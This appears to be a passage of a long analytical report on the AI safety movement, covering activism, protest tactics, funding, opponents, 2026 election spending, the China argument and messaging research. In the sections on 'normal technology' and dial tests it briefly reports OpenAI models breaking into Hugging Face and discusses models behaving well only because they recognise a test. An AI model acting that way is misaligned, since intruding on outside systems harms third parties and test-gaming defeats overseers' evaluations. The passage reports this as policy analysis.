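The best reply to Leicht comes from Alex McCoy of Humans First, who says that Congress will legislate on AI either way and that the groups that organise will shape the result. If he is right, staying out of politics won't protect good policy from the crowd, because the crowd and the industry's lobbyists will write the policy without the experts. Leicht concedes part of this, admitting that there is a huge knowledge gap between insiders and everyone else and that he has no solution to it.

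Polarisation is a separate worry. If Democrats adopt AI safety as their cause, Republicans may reject it, and passing a law might then require one party to control the White House and both houses of Congress. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) disagrees, arguing that a politician who takes up a popular position gains support and does the position little harm. One example is President Trump's retreat on tariffs, which were unpopular, in the face of intense partisan criticism.

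That usefully corrects the idea that any partisan ally harms the cause. But the examples are few, and Trump may have retreated on tariffs because of the financial markets. Climate policy is a counterexample, since most American voters express concern about the climate and the parties are still far apart on it. Here, reducing one of the two risks tends to increase the other. As garrison suggests, Trump may be the only person who could impose a freeze on frontier development, so campaigners need allies on the right as well as a large audience on the left. The March declaration, which the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats endorsed, is a sensible attempt to find both.

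### The case for activism

Campaigners start from the polls. Their argument has five steps too:

1. Most people already want companies to develop AI more slowly and carefully.
2. Politicians feel little pressure to act, because few of those people treat AI as a priority or contact anyone about it.
3. Insiders can't supply the pressure. There are too few of them, and many depend on AI companies.
4. Campaigners could organise enough sympathisers to change what politicians do.
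5. The movement should therefore put much more of its effort into campaigning.

The polls support the first two premises fairly well, at least in the United States. On the third, Wiblin argues that professionals can't show politicians what ordinary people think, however many reports they write. He wants readers to write to, call and visit their representatives, because politicians take contact more seriously when it required effort from a constituent. Politicians also dislike the prospect of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about.

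The claim that insiders depend on the companies is also well supported. Three of the experts quoted in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* thought the field was too close to the big AI developers. Researchers on a company's payroll may come to want their employer to win the race, and contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to people "super concerned about climate change" founding the three biggest oil companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, goes further and wants humanists to replace effective altruists as leaders, because he considers effective altruists too willing to hand the future to AI.

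Leaving the AI companies doesn't end the dependence on their success. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. Chen asked colleagues how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Campaign groups funded by the same donors have the same problem, so moving from research to protest doesn't by itself make anyone independent of the companies.

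AI companies also depend on their researchers. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes that period's successes to a strong shared culture and to the bargaining power of workers whose skills were scarce. The thousand or so employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have some of the same power, since a company can ignore a thousand outside protesters more easily than a thousand of its own engineers. Their bargaining power will shrink if AI takes over more of their work, so they have reason to use it soon.

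So the third premise is only partly true, because insiders can pressure their own companies but can't make senators fear losing an election.

The fourth premise is the weakest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* includes the case of Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, whose board of aldermen voted in October 2024 to remove data centres from its permitted land uses. Residents had pressed officials who could stop the project with a single vote, but campaigners against superintelligence need a national law and probably an agreement with China. PauseAI has also been inviting the public to join for more than three years, so a lack of invitations can't fully explain why so few people have joined.

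Sherman, who now runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, thinks people need persuading "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. His view fits the evidence that many people are concerned but few act. It is still a guess that more confidence would lead them to act, and the small turnouts so far don't strongly support it.

### Do extreme protests help or hurt?

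A campaign also has to decide how disruptive to be. Sociologists call the part of a movement that uses more extreme methods its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps the moderates. A radical flank might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more after reading about another group in the same movement that used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group's behaviour was the same in every version, so it seemed less radical only by comparison. The radical group's tactics produced this effect, but its agenda did not.

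*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three other experiments, which covered animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Inflammatory rhetoric, blocked traffic or damaged property made people identify less with a movement and support its cause less. According to the paper, such tactics are nonetheless good at winning publicity.

The results are compatible because one concerns support for a moderate group and the other concerns support for the cause. In *The Radical Flank*, participants read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was nonviolent, violent or a mix of both. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the second. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the movement's tactics.

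Researchers also found some evidence outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. This is a correlation over two weeks, and other news could have contributed to it.

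This applies only partly to AI. Friends of the Earth is a household name in Britain, so the public had a moderate group to prefer. Few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and someone angry with one may blame both. ControlAI also can't count on its demand for a ban to make milder proposals look moderate, because a radical agenda had no such effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

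AI safety also differs from the climate and animal rights groups in these studies, which wanted more support. It already has a good deal of support but gets very little attention. A tactic that loses some sympathy but attracts a lot of publicity might therefore be more worthwhile for AI campaigners than for those groups. It would work only if the coverage were about AI rather than the protesters, which nobody can guarantee.

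Violence is wrong, and it is also a much worse strategy. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years. PauseAI immediately said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. Posting in a group's open forum doesn't make someone its representative, but many readers won't make that distinction.

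PauseAI's response was probably good strategy as well as good ethics. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. But a condemnation after an attack may help less than distancing did in the experiment if readers see it as damage control.

### Are grassroots groups underfunded?

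On 25 November 2026 Vael Gates published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a collaborative roundup of AI safety groups that organise ordinary members of the public. Gates (2026) argues that these groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and that grassroots advocacy is arguably its most underfunded area. The shortage affects both ordinary charities and the American nonprofits that may lobby without the legal limits on charities. Gates adds that groups which expect to run out of money become timid and pass up ambitious plans, and that money would be most useful within weeks.

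According to the roundup, the organisations wrote most of their own entries, and nobody independently verified them. Gates has worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded one such group, Humans in Control, so this view is informed but not detached.

The groups probably receive little money, since they can pay so few people. Whether they are underfunded depends on what they would achieve with more. One large funder's judgement has had a lot of influence on funding. Todd wrote some time ago in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. When one donor supplies most of the money, a whole strategy can lack funding because a few people doubt it or fear for their reputation.

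Inside work and campaigning can be compared using a rough model in which a good law needs both a workable proposal that officials trust, with probability *q*, and enough political pressure to pass it, with probability *r*. If the two are independent, the chance of a good law is *q* × *r*. With invented values of 0.6 for *q* and 0.1 for *r*, it is 6 percent. More inside work that raised *q* to 0.7 would make it 7 percent, while more campaigning that raised *r* to 0.2 would make it 12 percent. Even if that campaigning reduced officials' trust in the experts, the chance would still be higher than 6 percent as long as *q* stayed above 0.3.

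On these numbers, Leicht could be right that a popular movement damages credibility and still be wrong to oppose one. That assumes campaigners can raise *r* by ten points with about the same resources researchers need to raise *q* by ten, which nobody has shown. But so few people work in advocacy that the field has hardly tried. The movement probably does rely too much on expertise, and the next hundred people to join would probably do more good organising than writing policy papers, provided some of them know how to organise.

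Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, complains that the field won't try things without "absolute concrete proof" that they will work. Funders could get better evidence fairly cheaply by paying for organisers in 20 congressional districts chosen at random from 40 similar ones. They could then compare those districts with the other 20 on how many constituents contacted their representatives and what those representatives did. The trial would take about a year. Gates thinks the chance to slow AI down will probably not last long. If he is right, donors may have to pay for the organisers before they know whether organising works.

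## Who disputes or opposes the movement, and how much does that limit it?

Some people think the movement's claims are wrong, others distrust the people who make them, and a few spend large sums to stop the laws it supports. People who disagree with the claims won't join, but better evidence might change their minds. An investor who expects regulation to be expensive is harder to persuade, and can help defeat a bill without convincing anyone that AI is safe.

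### Could AI be a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed case against the movement in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could change society as much as electricity or the internet did, and they count both as normal technologies. They reject the idea of AI as a highly autonomous superintelligence that people would struggle to control.

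Their case starts from how slowly people adopt new technology. Researchers may invent a method in a month, but someone has to turn it into a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings around them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that a model's test results don't show whether products built on it are useful. Adoption is slowest where errors can kill, as in hospitals, so people should have time to notice problems and correct them.

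Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that however clever a system is, it can act only through the access people give it, and engineers already know many ways to limit access and monitor a program. In reply to Bostrom's paperclip story, they argue that a system that took orders so literally would have bungled small jobs first, so nobody would have put it in charge of a large one. They regard deception by models as an important engineering problem, but not one bound to end in disaster.

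If they are right, drastic measures could do harm. A rule that let only a few companies hold powerful models would concentrate power, and one theft or mistake at any of those companies could then affect everybody. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their advice to governments as reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

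oliviahelens thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their conclusion a non sequitur, because effects that arrive gradually at first may not stay gradual.

Events in 2026 fit the claim about slow adoption better than the claim about control. AI's abilities grew much faster than its effects on employment and economic growth. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. One of the OpenAI models was still in internal testing, so it could do damage outside the company before any hospital or bank adopted it. They could fairly reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which OpenAI investigated and could fix. That reply is weaker if models behave well on small jobs only because they recognise a test, which they are increasingly able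 to do.

The pair published a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a discussion in which Kapoor would present AI as more like electricity than a runaway superintelligence. The discussion was scheduled for that January, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Their dispute with the movement depends heavily on whether a system could pass years of low-stakes tests and then misbehave once it had real power. One clear case of this would damage their argument more than any number of mathematical proofs.

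According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the argument doesn't extend to laws about the harms of present AI systems, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. A person can therefore accept the whole argument and still want those laws.

### Why do people distrust the warnings?

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. Some critics see such warnings as advertising, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful. Others suspect a plan to burden competitors. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the pro-regulation election network that Anthropic chiefly funds, mentions critics who think Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its business. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, comparing sincere safety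 campaigners to the Baptists who supported America's ban on alcohol, and some company heads to the bootleggers who profited from it.

Regulation can favour large companies. If a safety licence costs $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion a year uses 1 percent of its budget on it, while a start-up that spends $20 million uses half. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. The suspicion is a good reason to read the details of any bill that Anthropic supports, but it isn't evidence that the danger from AI is imaginary.

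Advertising is a poor explanation for the warnings. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, who had nothing to sell, wrote about machines that nobody could stop in time. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. If talk of catastrophe helped sales, AI companies should also be glad when politicians take it up, but OpenAI's president has helped pay for campaigns against strict regulation.

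Researchers in AI ethics have a different complaint. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

There is little sign that talk of extinction has crowded out other problems, although it could, because attention and legislative time are limited. The only enacted law on Steptoe's list dealt with a present harm, and survey experiments have not found that reading about extinction makes people care less about such harms. The complaint is stronger about money. Coefficient Giving could have spent some of its AI safety budget on fighting scams or biased software, though its donors might otherwise have chosen a different cause.

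Critics on both the left and the right call the movement ideological. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced longtermism and several related ideas back to eugenics. On the right, Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races*, allies of President Trump have started attacking Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism. Curi also notes that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many leading AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

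Much of this is a fair description of the movement's early members and main donors. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since a belief can have an unattractive history and still be true. Fear of a catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism either, since a father who cares only about his own children has reason enough to worry about a catastrophe in the next 20 years. Still, a small group with similar backgrounds may overlook objections that outsiders would raise, and politicians can attack a few rich philanthropists more easily than a worried majority of the public.

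### Who pays to stop AI laws?

Much of the opposition takes place in letters to legislators and in private meetings, such as those between companies and British ministers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. But lobbyists don't always win. Many technology companies favored a proposal to restrain state AI laws for ten years, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025.

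Election spending is easier to trace. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override stricter state ones. The case for this is partly self-serving, but a small company may also struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. However, a weak federal law would cancel strong state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

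Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists donations of $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network supports Democratic candidates through one arm, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. It took this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and the two share a strategist. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

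Leading the Future says that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that official filings showed $50.8 million. The larger figure includes nonprofits that disclose little. It may also include promises, since Andreessen and Horowitz each gave half of their $25 million in February 2026, after that period ended. Even an inflated total can help the network, because a legislator who fears an expensive attack may drop an AI bill before anyone has bought an advertisement.

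Other technology companies pay for campaigns too. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta both back another super PAC. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned website, lists two dormant Meta committees with a combined $65 million. If that is right, Meta alone could later pay for a much larger campaign.

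The movement and its allies have election money too. Public First, founded in response to Leading the Future, supports candidates in both parties who want binding rules for frontier AI companies. Citation Needed reports that Anthropic disclosed giving $20 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, while Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts Anthropic's total at $40 million. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company's gifts can't be spent on campaigns. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, and five other employees gave more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Anthropic's restricted money may also help indirectly, by paying for advocacy that the group would otherwise have to fund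 from gifts it could spend on elections.

Two newer groups are more hostile to the industry as a whole. Technology workers and teachers' unions support Guardrails Alliance, and a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls the groups "AI populists" because they think the main problem is who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it.

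Gage puts election spending up to 6 November at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for Public First, the populists and their allies. Citation Needed gives a higher figure, $37.6 million, for Leading the Future alone. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, which would leave about $41 million for the others. So the industry's committees spent either much less than the other side or about the same. Cryptocurrency committees spent $170.5 million in the same elections, so AI companies and their investors could probably have spent far more.

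### What did the spending achieve in November 2026?

In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in primaries, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Axios considered the winners almost certain to reach Congress because the seats were so Republican, but one of them, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

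The biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had beaten a candidate without gaining an obvious ally. It may have thought a warning to other legislators was worth the money, but Public First had shown that it would defend a legislator under attack.

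Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Such spending can earn a future legislator's gratitude and improve the network's record of picking winners, but it hardly affects who wins. Among close races, the network spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $5.2 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements that, according to Newsweek, accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs.

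| Network | Main backers | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one Florida House race |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

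The populists' record looks better than it is. Gage reports that they went "11 for 11", but that counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people on the list were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

Public First's results are a better test, because it supported candidates from both parties. Its winning Democrats included Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Its losing Republicans included Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, on whom it spent $1.5 million, and Scott Singer in Florida, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. In most of these races, a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the AI money does.

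Headlines about the technology industry's humiliation may also mislead. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side with cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But $64 million of that money was cryptocurrency spending on Ohio's Senate race, which had little to do with AI.

The industry's donors had grown doubtful even before the vote. In June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, Curi reports. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash in both parties.

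Leading the Future remains a threat. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group had $31 million in reserve in the summer. After the election it had just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. How much this frightens legislators depends on why they think candidates lost. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, described the election as a test of whether people would see industry money as a central cause of defeat. Both sides therefore have a reason to overstate their influence.

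### Would slowing down let China win?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China. Gage lists this among the beliefs of Leading the Future's backers. For the argument to work against a slowdown, the leading country must gain a large and lasting advantage from AI. China must be close enough to take the lead if America slows, and unwilling to slow down in return. A Chinese lead in AI must also be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe from hurrying.

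People who fear AI can still support the race to build it. oliviahelens thinks that, precisely because AI isn't a normal technology, the West must keep control of AI's direction and must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. A campaigner who persuades such a person that AI is extremely powerful may only strengthen their support for the race.

Campaigners usually reply that no country would win by building a system that nobody can control, since an American AI that escaped would endanger Americans as much as a Chinese one would. Many also want an agreement with China instead of a halt in America alone. Because few factories make advanced chips, governments might find it easier to check that both sides were complying. Such an agreement would still be difficult, because each side would gain by cheating and software is easier to hide than missiles.

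An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent but raise the chance of Chinese leadership from 20 to 40 percent. Let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe and *L* the harm from Chinese leadership. Slowing down is worthwhile if

0.03 × *C* > 0.20 × *L*,

which is true if a catastrophe would be at least seven times as bad. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe means extinction would probably agree to that. But a careless Chinese developer could cause the catastrophe too. If the slowdown therefore cut the risk only to 9.5 percent, a catastrophe would have to be more than 40 times as bad as Chinese leadership. The case for a slowdown in one country depends greatly on what the other would do, and so does the case against it.

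The China argument is also much weaker against most laws legislators are considering. America might lose its lead because of a two-year halt, but independent tests or legal protection for whistleblowers would probably cause only short delays. The argument doesn't justify Congress overriding state laws either, unless those laws would slow development substantially.

This argument doesn't seem to have turned voters against regulation. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, and 81 percent preferred guardrails while 6 percent wanted no regulation. In a separate poll of toss-up House districts, 69 percent prioritized keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. The institute is an advocacy group, but the results in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* fit Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans want both safety and a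 lead over China. The argument matters more inside government, where the Pentagon has openly put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment".

### Does opposition keep people out of the movement?

Organised opposition can't be the main reason the movement is small, because the movement was already small before that opposition formed. Leading the Future started one month before McAleese's count, when the field was about 25 years old. A super PAC also doesn't stop a student from applying for a fellowship or joining a march.

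The opposition may even have brought people and money into the movement. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the rise to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor and effective altruist in New York, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want politicians to fear a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". The sums are large enough to suggest a real reaction, although fundraisers have an incentive to tell such stories.

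Opponents have far more influence over laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election and expects Democrats to have as many as 56 senators. But as Leading the Future pointed out, most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would still have to agree. President Trump could also veto the bill. Republican votes may be getting harder to win, since Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties had fewer opportunities to cooperate on AI as lobbying became more coordinated and AI became attached to issues on which they already disagreed. A small, well-paid group of opponents can therefore stop a bill even if most voters want it.

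Disagreement probably keeps more people out of the movement than lobbying does, especially among experienced AI researchers. Many of the experts in Field's survey thought catastrophic risks were overstated. A researcher who finds Narayanan and Kapoor convincing has little reason to leave a good job for a safety institute, and safety organisations are short of experienced researchers. Disagreement explains much less about why few members of the wider public join, because only a minority of them say they are unconcerned.

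Distrust seems to affect which groups people join more than whether they act. The teachers' unions that want AI rules put their money into Guardrails Alliance, not into a network funded by an AI company. Safety advocates are also divided about the companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Depending on which approach they favor, advocates may see Anthropic as an opponent or as the best hope available.

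## What makes warnings about AI persuasive, and what makes them fail?

Many people hear warnings about AI, tell pollsters they are worried, and do nothing more. This may be partly because of how the warnings are worded and who gives them.

### Why is the risk hard to explain?

People who warn about frontier AI risk have to describe something that has never happened and can't say how likely it is, whereas a doctor who tells a smoker to quit can point to millions of deaths and quote the odds. Veiga notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Speakers sound unsure if they admit this, but giving a firm number would mean claiming to know more than anyone does.

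Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list three psychological obstacles to warning people about AI. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could at least point to Hiroshima, and when the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear war in 1983, many viewers still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

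That example also counts against the first obstacle, because large crowds marched against nuclear war even though it means death on an enormous scale. Trippenbach and colleagues took the three obstacles from general psychology, so it is uncertain how much each one matters for AI.

Vocabulary is an easier problem to fix. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a meeting in Berkeley where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, advised video creators on how to talk about extinction. He told them that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to most people. He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that when he said "I think we might all die," they wanted to hear more.

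The speaker's employer can also make a warning less persuasive, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies building the technology. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Far more people distrust the companies' leaders in general.

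### Can plain words be accurate?

The technical claim about "mesa-optimizers" is that training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective may differ from the one the training rewarded.

A plain version of the warning might read, "Companies train an AI by rewarding good results. The AI may learn to pursue a goal other than the one the company intended because both earned the same rewards, and the company may not notice until the two goals call for different actions."

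This is accurate, and most adults could follow it. But the technical claim covers only models that weigh possible actions and choose among them. The agent that ran to the coin's old spot may have learned only a habit of going there. The plain word "goal" covers both cases, although a model that plans is more dangerous because it can find ways around obstacles. It is also worth adding that an AI needn't be conscious or evil to have such a goal, since some of the people ControlAI briefed didn't realise this.

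"AI could turn against us" would fit on a placard, but it leaves out the explanation altogether.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI's existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival), its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

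The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
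| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines modestly raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe. The average rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 percent of people had moved up one step and everyone else had stayed put.

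Three experiments gave no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, though the paper's title is slightly too confident. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Critics of extinction warnings could point to the −0.42 in May, which suggests that participants took immediate harms less seriously after reading about extinction. But that result narrowly missed significance (corrected *p* = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not repeat it.

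*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, welcomes the result but objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" in a post announcing the paper. It fairly points out that if the phrase shows any bias, the bias is against the movement, which makes a finding in the movement's favour more believable.

An experiment on individuals can't show how extinction warnings affect institutions. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction without neglecting either, but a regulator with ten staff has to decide what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, therefore considers the warnings' effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

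### Which themes work best?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

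Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them, even the top one, would make someone act. Three messages may also be too few to represent a theme. A short story about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, while the other two messages averaged about neutral. A better extinction message might also have done better than the three tested.

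Many people worry about losing control of AI, despite its low ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of the public express concern about it in various polls, while 57 percent in their own five-country survey were concerned about jobs. People seem to have both worries, but to find jobs more compelling when they must choose. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a similar pattern. Twenty-six percent of people disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the most common reason, given by 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more.

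Most of the paper's authors work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, specialises in marketing. That gives them a motive to find a message that works, but no obvious motive to favour warnings about jobs over warnings about extinction.

The closeness of the threat may not explain why people respond to warnings about jobs. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang randomly told participants that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was decades away. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

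Campaigners probably can't make people care just by predicting an early date for advanced AI, because people have heard many forecasts about technology. An event that has already happened may be more convincing.

### Who and what do people believe?

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some support to that idea. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part, then discuss it. The research firm Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

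In late July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, danger that had seemed like "conjecture" in July now seemed real.

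This result is promising, but the design was weak. Engagious published no numbers and changed other parts of the script at the same time. The argument that AI makes people dumber had failed because AI users didn't think it was making *them* dumber, so Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new script also included an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point, while Trippenbach and colleagues fear that Hollywood makes the danger seem unreal. Both could be right if films help people picture a real event but make an imagined one easier to dismiss.

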